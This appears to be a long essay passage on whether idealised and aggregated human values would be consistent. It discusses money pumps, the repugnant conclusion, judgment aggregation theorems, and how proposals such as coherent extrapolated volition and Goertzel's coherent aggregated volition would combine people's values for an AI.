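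With factual beliefs, we can say why the order of the evidence should not affect the conclusion. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is as likely as not to have an infection, so the odds are 1 to 1. One test result triples the odds and another halves them. She should finish with odds of 3 to 2 in either order, because 1 × 3 × ½ = 1 × ½ × 3. (This assumes that each result would be equally informative without the other.) If her conclusion depends on the order, she has made a mistake that an idealised self with good inference would not make. There is no comparable formula for adjusting principles to cases. One philosopher may reason from the push to a principle and then to the side track, and another may go the other way, with each taking only reasonable steps.

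A person who heard every argument at the start would still have to think about them one at a time, so the order could still affect their conclusion. But an extrapolation procedure could model the same person many times, with the arguments in different orders. Ten arguments can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so the procedure might have to rely on a sample. If nearly all the versions of the person agreed, the order would not matter much. If they disagreed, that would be what Yudkowsky calls spread, and the procedure could leave the question open.

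The versions could also meet and explain how they reached different views. Some would probably change their minds on learning that they held a principle only because of the case they saw first, which full information would include. Others might decide that they had been lucky to see the right case first. They could then still disagree about what to do with the trolley, even though each had consistent views and knew exactly where those views came from.

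## Would one person's idealised values be consistent with each other?

Idealisation would probably make a person's moral beliefs consistent, because someone who reasons well and notices a contradiction can't keep believing both sides. It is less likely to make all her preferences obey the axioms of rational choice, and it may leave her wanting things that cannot both happen. She would be glad to lose some of these conflicts, but others might remain because every way of removing them would require giving up a judgement she is sure of.

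### Circular preferences

A traveller might prefer visiting Lisbon to Vienna, Vienna to Oslo, and Oslo to Lisbon. If she had a ticket to Lisbon, she would pay a ticket seller a dollar to swap it for one to Oslo, another dollar to swap Oslo for Vienna, and a third to swap Vienna for Lisbon. She would then have the ticket she started with and three dollars less, and would be willing to make the same trades again.

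Like the diner with his pizza toppings, she lacks choice coherence but hasn't contradicted herself. She might be contradicting herself if she believed that Lisbon was better than Vienna, Vienna better than Oslo, and Oslo better than Lisbon. Some philosophers think "better than" works like "taller than", in which case those three beliefs can't all be true.

Philosophers call someone in her position a money pump. According to Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a pattern of preferences is irrational if, in some possible situation, an otherwise rational person who foresaw every offer would still end up paying to keep a thing that refusing all the offers would have left them at no cost. The traveller may never meet such a seller, but Gustafsson thinks her rationality shouldn't depend on whom she happens to meet.

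The story about the three trades fails this test, because a traveller who knew about all three offers would foresee that if she accepted the second, she would also accept the third and end up back with the Lisbon ticket, three dollars poorer. She would rather keep the Oslo ticket, so she would stop after the first trade, having paid one dollar for a city she prefers.

Gustafsson describes a different series of offers that works even on a traveller with foresight:

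1. She can pay a dollar to keep her Lisbon ticket, and the seller will go away.
2. If she refuses, she can swap Lisbon for Vienna for free.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap Lisbon for Oslo for free.

She works backwards from the third offer, when she would take Oslo. Refusing the second offer therefore means going to Oslo. She prefers Vienna, so she would accept the second offer. Refusing the first means going to Vienna, and she would rather pay a dollar and go to Lisbon. So she pays, although she could have kept her ticket for nothing by refusing all three offers.

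The obvious reply is that she should refuse all three offers. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a LessWrong post, argues that a person who can see the whole series of offers need not treat each choice as if it were her last. She could plan to keep her ticket and stick to the plan.

Gustafsson answers that she would still prefer Oslo at the third offer, so sticking to the plan would mean choosing something she likes less. She might change her preferences when she adopts the plan, but then they no longer run in a circle, and "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". Or she might care about keeping to her plans for its own sake. Gustafsson thinks this would be irrational too, because by the third offer her reason for making the plan has gone.

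This last answer is the least convincing. As Gustafsson recognises, it goes beyond the usual formal theory of choice by restricting what people may rationally care about. Plenty of people want to be someone who sticks to a decision, and they needn't believe anything false. So the argument seems to prove only that the traveller can't at once keep her circular preferences, always choose by them alone, and be sure of never paying for nothing. Most people in her position would give up the circular preferences.

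She might also deny that her preferences are circular. Grace (2021) points out in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home hasn't wasted her money if she wanted to spend some time in Paris. Gustafsson discusses a person who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and rather visit Rome than climb a mountain. This person would nevertheless climb the mountain if the only alternative was staying at home, because staying would then be cowardly. If staying at home out of cowardice is a different outcome from just staying at home, these preferences aren't circular.

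But if every difference counted, nobody could have circular preferences. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as different only if a person could rationally care about the difference. This is sensible, but it means we can't tell whether someone's preferences are circular without a view on what is worth caring about.

Even if the traveller agrees to break the circle, the argument doesn't determine where she should go. Reversing any one of her three preferences would make her ranking consistent, and which one she reverses determines which city comes top. Grace expects that people who reform such preferences will usually end up much as they were, but less conflicted, and suspects there may be no well-defined right way to do it. If the traveller would pay $200 to go to Lisbon rather than Vienna, but only $2 to go to Oslo rather than Lisbon, reversing the second preference would change her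 least. Reversing the weakest preference is a reasonable rule, but she could use a different one.

### The nearby child and the distant child

The man with the expensive coat has a similar problem, but his three judgements can't all be true. He believes that he must ruin the coat to save the child drowning in front of him, that he may buy such a coat instead of saving a distant child, and that the two cases are morally alike. He could become consistent by giving up any one of these judgements, and logic doesn't determine which one he should give up.

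He could consider how sure he is of each. Suppose he is 95% confident of the first, 80% of the second and 70% of the third. At most two of them can be true, so his confidence in the three should add up to no more than 200%. It adds up to 245%, so he has to cut at least 45 percentage points. He could do this by lowering his confidence that he may buy the coat to 35%, or his confidence that the cases are alike to 25%. Probability theory gives him no reason to prefer either change.

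Facts would help if his judgements depended on them. Perhaps he thinks it is acceptable to buy the coat, but only because he assumes charities waste donations. If he learned his donation would almost certainly save a child, he would lose that reason. But if he thinks people owe more to someone in front of them than to someone far away, no information about charities will change his mind. Two idealised people could then resolve the conflict in opposite ways and both be consistent.

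### Adding people and sharing equally

The man can at least find a way out that he is willing to accept. Population ethics, which asks how good outcomes are when they contain different numbers of people, contains conflicts in which every way out seems bad. Compare three worlds, on a scale where 0 is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it:

| World | People | Total welfare | Average welfare |
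|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 at 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| A+ | the same 100 at 10, plus 100 at 4 | 1,400 | 7 |
| B | 200 at 8 | 1,600 | 8 |

A+ seems no worse than A. The original people are just as well off, and the extra people have lives worth living. We can suppose the two groups live on separate islands and never meet, so neither harms the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* bases this comparison on the idea that adding worthwhile lives cannot make an outcome worse.

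B seems better than A+. Moving from A+ to B, half the people lose 2 and the other half gain 4, so total and average welfare both rise, and everyone is equally well off. If A+ is at least as good as A, and B is better than A+, then by transitivity B is better than A.

Some people will accept that. But we can repeat both steps, each time doubling the population and then sharing welfare equally at four-fifths of the previous level:

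| Times repeated | People | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 200 | 8 | 1,600 |
| 2 | 400 | 6.4 | 2,560 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 1.07 | 109,951 |
| 21 | 209,715,200 | 0.09 | 19,342,813 |

By transitivity, the last world is better than the first, although everyone in it has a life barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion. According to Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, Parfit's original claim was that for any population of at least ten billion people, however excellent their lives, some vastly larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. In one version, the people in the larger population have no pleasures except potatoes and muzak.

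Most philosophers who have written about this conclusion find it hard to accept. But anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise or a step in the reasoning that led to it.

### Accepting the conclusion or dropping a judgement

The simplest way to stay consistent is to accept the conclusion. Michael Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* argues that our intuition against it is among those we have most reason to revise. One reason to doubt the intuition is that nobody can picture 210 million lives, so we may be imagining a few dull ones and giving too little weight to how many there are. An idealised self with a perfect imagination wouldn't have this limitation and might accept the conclusion. But she would also see more clearly what the people in the first world have that those in the last one lack, so we can't assume she would accept it.

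She could instead deny that adding people is harmless. Perhaps A+ is worse than A because it contains inequality, or because people deserve better lives than the newcomers have. A person who cares about average welfare would also say that A+ is worse, since the average falls from 10 to 7. But he would also have to say that adding one person in misery, at −10, is better than adding the hundred at 4, since that lowers the average only to 9.8. According to *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013), an encyclopedia entry, theories that avoid the conclusion often have other implausible results like this.

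Or she could deny that B is better than A+. She would then have to say that a loss of 2 for each of the best-off people matters at least as much as a gain of 4 for each of as many worse-off people. She might believe this because she thinks the finest things in life matter more than anything else, but most people would find it harsh.

Rejecting one of these judgements may not be enough, because Arrhenius has proved similar results from weaker assumptions. In *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* (2022), he says we can replace the judgement about addition with claims that are much harder to deny. One of these is roughly that adding some number of horrible lives would be worse than adding some number of good ones. An idealised person who knew these proofs would know that every consistent position on the subject includes something that seems clearly wrong at first sight.

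### Giving up transitivity

Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have suggested a different response: keep the judgements and give up transitivity. Temkin discussed this in *Intransitivity and the mere addition paradox* in 1987, and Rachels later wrote *Repugnance or Intransitivity: A Repugnant But Forced Choice*. The idea has some appeal because different things seem to matter in different comparisons. When we compare A with A+, we ask whether the newcomers' lives are worth living. When we compare A+ with B, we think about equality. When we compare the first world with the last, we are struck by how much the best lives have lost. If the relevant considerations change from one pair to another, we may have no reason to expect the results to form a single ranking.

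Someone who defines "better" as "what ought to be preferred" can deny that "better than" is transitive without contradicting herself, because what she ought to prefer may depend on which options she is comparing. *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* mentions an old tradition of defining the word this way. This is a reply to the objection that "better than" is transitive by definition, so reasoning logically would lead anyone who denied it to change their mind.

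More seriously, giving up transitivity doesn't solve the problem. Arrhenius changes the example so that the original people also gain when the newcomers arrive. In our first step, they would rise from 10 to 10.5, which makes A+ seem better than A, not merely no worse. If we do this at every step, each world is better than the one before it, and the first is better than the last. Whichever world someone picks from the whole series, she could have picked a better one.

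If the right choice is one whose outcome is at least as good as every alternative, all her choices are wrong. She could accept this as a tragic dilemma, but Arrhenius doubts that a plausible morality would leave a person with no permissible option. Or she could say that morality doesn't apply in such cases. But if we add the option of a world in which everyone's life is terrible, choosing it is surely wrong, so morality must still rule out some options.

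Perhaps she should judge choices directly, without first ranking the worlds. Whether a choice is permissible often depends on what else is available. In one of Parfit's examples, a woman can have a child with a mild disability or have no child, and we may think that either choice is permissible. If she could also have the same child without the disability, choosing the disability would seem wrong. This dependence on the alternatives is reasonable, so the paradox might disappear once we ask only what to do.

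Arrhenius shows that it comes back. Suppose someone has to choose one of four worlds:

- *Excellent*: everyone has an excellent life.
- *Mixed*: the same number of people have even better lives, and a huge crowd have lives barely worth living.
- *Equal*: as many people as in *Mixed* are all equally well off, slightly better off than that crowd, and average welfare is higher than in *Mixed*.
- *Equal-plus*: the same as *Equal*, except that everyone is slightly better off, though their lives are still barely worth living.

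Choosing *Equal* is wrong, because *Equal-plus* is better for everyone. If *Equal* is wrong, so is *Mixed*, which has the same number of people, less welfare and more inequality. If *Mixed* is wrong, so is *Excellent*, because in *Mixed* as many people as in *Excellent* have even better lives, and everyone else's life is worth living. And if *Excellent* is wrong, so is *Equal-plus*, because it is better for some people to have excellent lives than for many to have lives barely worth living. So all four choices are wrong, even without assuming that "better than" is transitive.

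An idealised person who gave up transitivity anyway wouldn't necessarily be irrational. She has compared an axiom with several moral judgements and found the judgements more convincing. Reflective equilibrium allows this, and Allais defended his own choices against Savage's axiom in a similar way. Unlike the gambler, she needn't believe anything false about the world. She also differs somewhat from the traveller, who probably has no attachment to her circular preferences and would be relieved to lose them.

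But anyone who could trade one of these worlds for another would be open to the same money pump as the traveller. She might accept a loss at every trade and end up with a worse version of the world she started with, which she presumably cares about. The judgements also still leave her with no acceptable choice from the whole series, so she has given up a plausible axiom for little in return. Rejecting transitivity therefore looks like a poor solution, though not an obvious error in reasoning. Anyone who did it deliberately would have to be willing to live with dilemmas.

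### Leaving some worlds unranked

Giving up completeness is less drastic. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone with incomplete preferences has no ranking of some pairs.

Parfit thought that some comparisons are imprecise, and would remain so even if we knew all the facts. He used careers as an example. Being a writer might be no better than being a doctor, and being a doctor no better than being a slightly less successful writer, although being the more successful writer is clearly better than being the less successful one. If the more successful writer's life and the doctor's were exactly equal in value, being a doctor would be better than being the less successful writer.

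This offers a way out of the original example. We agreed only that A+ is no worse than A. We can conclude that B is better than A only if we also assume that "no worse" means "at least as good". If A and A+ are instead unranked, and B is better than A+, it follows only that B is not worse than A. "Not worse" can fail to carry over from step to step, so the last world could be worse than the first even if "better than" is transitive.

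If the original people gain as well, this no longer works, because A+ then seems clearly better than A. Parfit later suggested that the imprecision lies in the next step. B has more welfare and more equality than A+, but the best things in people's lives are slightly worse, and these values conflict.

Arrhenius doubts that they have to conflict. The people in A+ and B could all enjoy the same music, friendships and achievements, and differ only in how much pain they suffer, with the pain shared more equally in B. He also describes a version of the last world, which Parfit called Roller-Coaster Z, where people have all the best things in life but suffer so much that their lives are barely worth living. An argument about losing the best things can't rule out the claim that this world is better than the first. A drab world of potatoes and muzak could in turn be slightly better for everyone than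 Roller-Coaster Z. If both claims are true, the drab world is better than the first, which is the repugnant conclusion.

Incomplete preferences therefore may not avoid every form of the conclusion, but they are easier to defend as rational. Suppose a woman can't rank a job as a writer against a job as a doctor, and an extra $100 on either salary wouldn't settle it. If she has the writing job with the extra $100, she could swap it for the medical job, and then swap that for the writing job without the $100. Neither swap would go against her preferences, but she would lose $100.

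She can avoid this by following a plan to stop after the first swap. Gustafsson describes a more complicated series of offers that he thinks would force someone like her to pay. But he accepts that his argument fails if rationality requires people to keep to their plans whenever they don't prefer to break them. He rejects that requirement because her reasons for the plan may no longer apply by the time she reaches the later choice. Still, keeping to the plan never requires her to take a job she likes less, whereas the traveller's plan requires her to refuse a ticket she wants.

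If an idealised person knew everything about two lives, or two worlds, and still had no ranking of them, it is hard to see what mistake she would be making. Her case would be better evidence that reason doesn't require completeness than that she was being irrational.

### Wanting a child and not wanting one

In *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, Feldman and Hazlett defend a more familiar kind of conflict. A woman wants to have a child because she would love to raise one and have a family. She also wants not to have one, because she values her freedom and worries about the life the child might have. She can't decide which would be better. They call this ambivalence, which means wanting something, wanting its opposite, and judging neither to be better overall.

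The wedding and the sickbed conflicted only because they fell on the same afternoon, but this woman's desires conflict in any possible circumstances, since she can't both have a child and not have one. If her desires were beliefs, one would have to be false.

Feldman and Hazlett argue that desires differ from beliefs because goodness differs from truth. A statement can't be both true and false, but an event can be good in one way and bad in another. If having a child would be good in some ways and not having one would be good in others, it makes sense to want both. Someone who wanted only one would be missing what is good about the other. They accept that the two options can't both be best, so they are not defending contradictory beliefs about what to do.

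It can still seem that she ought to make up her mind. A recovering addict may want a drug but judge that it would be better not to take it, and that settles which side he is on. Feldman and Hazlett describe four situations in which it is reasonable not to reach such a judgement. We can ask what idealisation would do in each:

- *The options seem equally good.* Full information would show whether they are. If so, she would know that neither is better, and her preferences could still be complete.
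- *The values can't be compared.* More information might not help, and her preferences would be incomplete.
- *The question is too complicated for her to answer.* This is the case that idealisation is best suited to fix, since her idealised self would know how each life would go.
- *Her values would change if she chose one option.* Her idealised self could predict the change but would still have to decide whether to judge by her values before it or after it.

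People often hesitate over having children or choosing a career because they don't know what would happen, so idealisation would probably remove much ordinary ambivalence, though not necessarily all of it.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that ambivalence is never desirable for its own sake, and that a person is better off being wholehearted. Feldman and Hazlett reply that if she picks a side, the desire she rejects may just become something alien that keeps bothering her. If she is committed both to her independence and to continuing her family, becoming wholehearted might also mean betraying one of those commitments. That seems right about some people, though others are relieved to have put a desire behind them.

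An idealising subjectivist can't use the main argument as it stands. Feldman and Hazlett defend the woman's desires by appealing to what is good about each option, but on the subjectivist's view, what is good for her depends on what her idealised self would want. The subjectivist can make the weaker claim that neither desire rests on a mistake, so correcting her mistakes gives us no reason to remove either.

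This is awkward for a procedure that treats muddle as a sign of trouble. The woman might feel some regret whether or not she had a child, much like Yudkowsky's person who would complain with or without the banana. If the designers kept extrapolating until one of her desires disappeared, they would get a clearer answer, but from someone who no longer cared about one side of the question. They could instead record that she wants both and let her choose. She can choose without first working out which is better, as people often do when they decide whether to have children.

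## Would consistency survive when many people's values are combined?

Consistency would not automatically survive. If an AI follows the majority on each question separately, its answers can contradict each other even though every person's answers are consistent. Requiring wide enough agreement prevents this, but it leaves more questions unanswered, and the group may still fail to accept simple consequences of its own views. CEV requires agreement but doesn't specify exactly how much. A rival proposal, coherent aggregated volition, is to find a consistent set of goals and beliefs close to the ones people hold now.

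### Consistent people, inconsistent groups

Suppose three idealised people disagree about whose wishes should count besides those of the living. Ann would add the wishes of the dead and of people not yet born. Ben would add only those of the dead, and Carla only those of the unborn. All three have their facts right, and each one's view is consistent.

| | p: count the dead | q: count the unborn | p and q: count both |
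|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carla | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

An AI that followed the majority on every question would have to count the dead, count the unborn, and not count both.

Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) retells an example in which a defendant is liable only if he had a valid contract and broke it. Two of the three judges think the contract was valid, and two think he broke it, but only one thinks both. He wins if the judges vote directly on liability and loses if they vote on the two grounds separately.

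List and Pettit also describe three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should do it only if the danger is serious, the device would work and they can afford the loss. Each worker doubts a different one of these conditions, so each condition has majority support, but nobody favours giving up the pay rise.

Majorities can also produce circular preferences. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla rank three uses for a piece of land:

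- Ann: forest, library, stadium
- Ben: library, stadium, forest
- Carla: stadium, forest, library

Ann and Carla prefer the forest to the library, Ann and Ben prefer the library to the stadium, and Ben and Carla prefer the stadium to the forest. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the group's preferences form a circle, like those of the traveller choosing between cities.

### Two impossibility theorems

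Majority voting isn't the only way to combine people's views, so a different rule might do better. List and Pettit considered every rule that meets three conditions:

- It gives a result for any combination of views, as long as each person's views are rational.
- It treats people alike, so it makes no difference who holds which views.
- It treats propositions alike, so if the same people accept two propositions, the group accepts both or neither.

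List and Pettit wanted the group's views to be rational in the same sense as each person's. The views should be complete, meaning that for each proposition, the group accepts either it or its negation. They should also be consistent and include every proposition under consideration that follows from them. List and Pettit proved that no rule can guarantee all this for a group of two or more people judging p, q, "p and q", and the negation of "p and q".

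Ann, Ben and Carla's case shows why. Under the last two conditions, whether the group accepts a proposition can depend only on how many people accept it. Two people accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not both", so the group must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "not p" and "p and q", which is also a contradiction. We can construct a similar case for any larger odd number of people. With an even number, half might accept "p and q" and half reject it, so the group would have to accept both that proposition and its negation, or neither.

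The economist Kenneth Arrow had already proved a similar result about preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), he asked which procedures could turn people's preferences into a collective ranking from better to worse, and the answer was that there are none. More exactly, if a finite group of at least two people has three or more options, no procedure meets all of these conditions:

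- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a complete and transitive ranking.
- If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank those two options.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences the group always adopts whatever the others want.

List and Pettit compared the two theorems in a later paper, also called *Aggregating sets of judgments*, and concluded that neither is a trivial consequence of the other.

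The fourth of Arrow's conditions may be the easiest to give up. Suppose each person gives two points to her first choice, one to her second and none to her third. Three people rank the forest first, the library second and the stadium third, while two rank the library first, the stadium second and the forest third. The library wins with 7 points, against 6 for the forest and 2 for the stadium. If the last two people then decide the stadium is worse than the forest, the forest wins by 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about whether the forest is better than the library. This is a little odd but not inconsistent, since points always add up to a ranking. Lederman and Greaves (2017), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, recommend giving up the same condition in a related problem, which arises for theories that use preferences between being one person in one situation and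 another person in another to compare how well off different people are.

### How much agreement is enough?

A group could accept only what a large share of its members accept, rather than try to settle every question. A short argument shows how large that share must be to keep the group's views consistent.

Suppose k propositions together form a contradiction, and a group accepts a proposition only if more than (k − 1)/k of its members do. If the group accepted all k propositions, fewer than 1/k of its members would not accept any given one. These shares add up to less than k × 1/k = 1, so at least one member must accept all k propositions and contradict herself. If every member is consistent, then, the group can't accept all k.

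When k = 3, the group accepts a proposition only if more than two thirds of its members do. In a group of 100, that means at least 67 people, so at most 33 fail to accept any given proposition the group accepts. For three such propositions, at most 99 people fail to accept one or more of them, so at least one person accepts all three. In Ann, Ben and Carla's case, exactly two thirds accept each of p, q and "not both", so the group accepts none of them.

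A minimal contradiction is one that would disappear if we removed any one of its propositions. In *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, Dietrich and List (2007) proved that a group using the same threshold for every proposition is guaranteed to avoid contradictions exactly when that threshold is above (z − 1)/z, where z is the size of the largest minimal contradiction. An earlier version of the result, which List and Pettit report, used the total number of propositions on which the group votes instead of z. For 50 unrelated proposals, that version requires more than 98% agreement, but a simple majority is enough because the only possible contradictions are between a proposal and its own negation. Similarly, when a group ranks k options, a threshold above (k − 1)/k prevents cycles in its preferences.

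But questions about how humanity should live are related, and preventing contradictions among many propositions can require nearly unanimous agreement. Imagine ten people with ten traditions, each of whom would abandon a different one. Nine of the ten want to keep any given tradition, and all ten agree that at least one should go. If the threshold were 85%, the group would decide to keep every tradition and also to drop at least one. This contradiction involves eleven propositions, and ruling out all contradictions of that size requires a threshold above 10/11, or about 91%.

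Even unanimity doesn't make combined values consistent if the individuals are inconsistent. If everyone had the traveller's circular preferences, everyone would agree on all three preferences in the circle.

### The price of agreement

The higher the threshold, the more questions the group has no view on. Ann, Ben and Carla all agree that the dead or the unborn should count, so the group accepts that. But it has no view on whether the dead should count, or on whether the unborn should. An AI could tell that it shouldn't consider only the living, but it couldn't tell whose wishes to add.

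The group can also fail to draw an obvious conclusion. Suppose that among 100 people, 40 would count both the dead and the unborn, 30 only the dead and 30 only the unborn. Seventy people would then count the dead and seventy would count the unborn, so both views pass the two-thirds threshold. But only 40 would count both and only 60 would reject counting both, so the group has no view on whether to count both. The group hasn't contradicted itself, but a person who accepted each view and wouldn't say whether she accepted both would seem confused. According to Dietrich and List, when minimal contradictions can involve three or more propositions, a group with a single threshold is guaranteed to accept everything that follows from its views only if that threshold is unanimity.

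The group could add the missing conclusions to its views, but it would then accept "p and q" even though 60 of its 100 members reject it.

Another solution is to take the questions in order and let earlier answers settle later ones. This always keeps the group consistent, but the result may depend on the order. If Ann, Ben and Carla vote first on whether the dead count and then on whether the unborn do, the majority says yes both times, so the group has to count both. If they vote first on whether to count both, the majority says no. They then vote to count the dead, so the unborn can't count.

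Dietrich and List give an example in which the order of voting also affects factual beliefs. The three members of a government are considering action against another country. A majority thinks the country has no weapons of mass destruction, a majority thinks action is right if and only if the country has them, and a majority wants to act. If the government votes on the fact and the principle first, it concludes that it should not act. If it votes on the action and the principle first, it concludes that the country has the weapons, although two of its three members believe it doesn't.

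This is a good reason to settle questions of fact before questions about what to do. An extrapolation that starts by giving everyone the facts already does much of this. But it doesn't help decide the order in which to take value questions, such as whether to consider the dead before the unborn.

Some disagreements cause none of these problems. List and Pettit describe one case, where people can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. People who disagree only about how many generations ahead to plan can form such a line, since anyone who wants to plan at least ten generations ahead also wants to plan at least five ahead. If the number of people is odd, the majority agrees with the person in the middle on every proposition, so the majority's views are consistent if hers are. Ann, Ben and Carla can't form such a line, because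 each is alone on one of the three propositions and would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends.

Discussion could therefore make a group more consistent without producing agreement, if it led people to see their disagreement as about how much of the same thing they want. CEV's clause about growing up farther together might have this effect, but does not ensure it.

### What CEV does when people disagree

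Yudkowsky describes coherence as strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, where those wishes are clear and predictable and nobody strongly opposes them. He doesn't give a threshold for how much agreement is needed, but he thinks it should be easier to block agreement than to create it.

The procedure allows people's wishes to conflict. Yudkowsky accepts that it might find nothing that humanity wants in this sense, and says that designers who got that answer should not compute something else just to have a result. In Arbital's example, people agree that they don't want a paperclip-making AI to destroy them, but disagree about pizza toppings. A helpful AI would stop the paperclip-maker and not interfere with the toppings. If the calculation found no agreement even about the paperclip-maker, the designers should suspect their definition of an extrapolated wish. But they shouldn't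 try a dozen definitions until one looks right, because that one might have faults they couldn't see.

In a 2008 comment, Yudkowsky explained that "coherent" in "coherent extrapolated volition" means the AI should act only on the coherent parts of people's extrapolated wishes. It doesn't mean that each person's extrapolated wishes are consistent. If a person could develop in several directions, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not choose for them. Suppose a man loves the feeling of heat in his mouth and has never realised that chillies and hot soup produce it in different ways. Once he knows, he might value the spice, the temperature, both or neither, and the AI would have no reason to pick one for him.

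This makes CEV cautious, but its caution doesn't guarantee consistency, because CEV counts how strongly people feel as well as how many agree. The argument for the threshold assumed that everyone has the same weight on every question. Suppose that Ben and Carla each mildly oppose counting the group they would leave out, but strongly oppose counting both groups, because the living would then have too little influence. We might measure the strength of their feelings like this:

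| | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the dead | Ann 2, Ben 2 | Carla 1 | 80% |
| Count the unborn | Ann 2, Carla 2 | Ben 1 | 80% |
| Don't count both | Ben 3, Carla 3 | Ann 2 | 75% |

All three propositions now have more than two thirds of the weighted support, so the contradiction returns. The AI could avoid it by adding up each person's score for each complete plan, since totals always form a ranking. But unless there is a tie, this method picks a winner no matter how little people agree, and CEV was meant to avoid doing that.

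Adding up scores also requires a way to compare the strength of different people's feelings. Economists often represent a person's preferences by numbers, but the scale is arbitrary. If Ann scores her options from 0 to 1,000 instead of from 0 to 10, her preferences are the same, but her scores count a hundred times as much in the total. The LessWrong post *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (lukeprog, 2011) discusses Arrow's theorem in connection with CEV. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai doubted that many people see the theorem as the main problem with combining preferences.

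Giving weight to strong feelings helps minorities protect what they care about most. According to Arbital, a small group who strongly oppose cruelty to animals could probably prevent it, since few people would gain much from it. But in a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to one way of weighting strong feelings. In that method, people bargain over the future, and if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person decides everything. Suppose everyone is consistent and makes no mistakes about probability, but 1% of people want everyone else to live in a hell that is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If the talks fail, the others can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing, so they would do better to give the 1% all the world's resources in return for not creating the hell.

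Yudkowsky gives a reason to hope for agreement. People who hate one another's groups want opposite things, so their wishes cancel out, whereas the wishes of people who love everyone add up. Better knowledge and clearer thinking should also remove disagreements that rest on mistakes. Both seem sensible reasons to expect some agreement, but the first has little to do with good reasoning. If the same superstition survived in most people's extrapolations, it would add up just as love does.

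### Goertzel's alternative

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought extrapolation relied too much on guesses about who people would become. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), he rewrites the story of Fred's plan to murder Steve as a story about marriage. Fred wants to marry Susie, but an AI finds that she reminds him of his mother, predicts that a wiser Fred would be disgusted by this, and concludes that he doesn't really want to marry her. Goertzel thought most people would be wary of an AI that treated them like this, and that discovering such things for oneself is part of being human.

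His proposal, coherent aggregated volition (CAV), starts from people's current goals and beliefs. It treats them together because what a goal means often depends on what a person believes. The aim is then to find a single set of goals and beliefs that does as well as possible on four measures: logical consistency, simplicity, average similarity to the sets people actually hold, and the amount of evidence for its beliefs.

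Goertzel preferred to search for a good set as a whole because of his experiments with a probabilistic reasoning program. He gave the program inconsistent beliefs and had it replace them one at a time with beliefs that fitted the others better. The result was sometimes very different from the original set, even when a similar set would have been consistent.

For example, suppose a historian dates the first letter in a pile to 1850 and the other four to 1840. She also thinks each letter comes from the same year as the next, though she is less confident of this for each later pair. She could remove the conflict by changing the first letter's date to 1840. If she instead changes the second letter's date to 1850, it conflicts with the third, but her beliefs fit together better than before because she was less sure that those two shared a year. She then changes the dates of the third, fourth and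 fifth letters for the same reason. Each change improves the fit, but she has changed four dates when changing one would have been enough.

Goertzel says this isn't quite the same as CEV. Someone extrapolating a person also has no reason to stay close to that person's current beliefs if they are wrong, and the first letter may really date from 1850. But the experiments show that a series of reasonable corrections can move someone far from where they started for no good reason.

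CAV explicitly aims for consistency but doesn't guarantee it either. It must balance consistency against the other three measures, and Goertzel leaves open how much weight each should have. For Ann, Ben and Carla, we can measure similarity by counting how many of each person's three answers a proposed set would change. The contradictory majority view changes only three answers in total, whereas the closest consistent sets change four. CAV would therefore reject the majority view only if consistency had enough weight, or if the designers made it a strict requirement.

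Even then, CAV might not have a single answer. Adopting Ann's, Ben's or Carla's view would change four answers in total, so the three views tie. But if we count only the answers about the dead and the unborn, not the one about counting both, adopting Ann's view changes two answers and adopting either of the others changes three, so Ann's view wins. Goertzel accepts that such choices would affect the result and that people might argue about them. He thinks CEV would have the same problem if anyone described it precisely enough. In a later proposal, which LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition* summarises, he stressed that he wanted a creative blend of people's values, not an average.

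CAV and CEV would treat a widespread superstition differently. Suppose 80% of people trust the almanac that is right only half the time. Under CAV, their trust would count in the almanac's favour, because the result has to resemble what people believe, but its poor record would count against it, so the outcome would depend on how the two are weighted. Goertzel wanted CAV to favour factual correctness without always overriding people's attitudes, and he expected it to keep more of humanity's bad features than CEV would.

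CEV would first give everyone the almanac's track record. People like Joan, who trusted it because of a false story, would change their minds, but people like Walter, who trust it whatever its record, would not. If most people were like Joan, CEV would deal with the superstition much better than CAV. If most were like Walter, CEV could act on the superstition, or even write it into the next procedure. CAV would still count the evidence against it, because evidence is one of CAV's fixed aims. But Goertzel also allows a version in which the measure of evidence depends partly on what people count as evidence, so Walter would have some influence over the measure too.

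## Can values that rest on no mistake still be irrational?

Some preferences involve no prediction that could turn out wrong, and David Hume thought that such preferences can't be irrational. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he held that a desire is unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't achieve their end. Otherwise, he thought, a person can prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" without being unreasonable. This follows from his view that reason concerns only truth and falsity.

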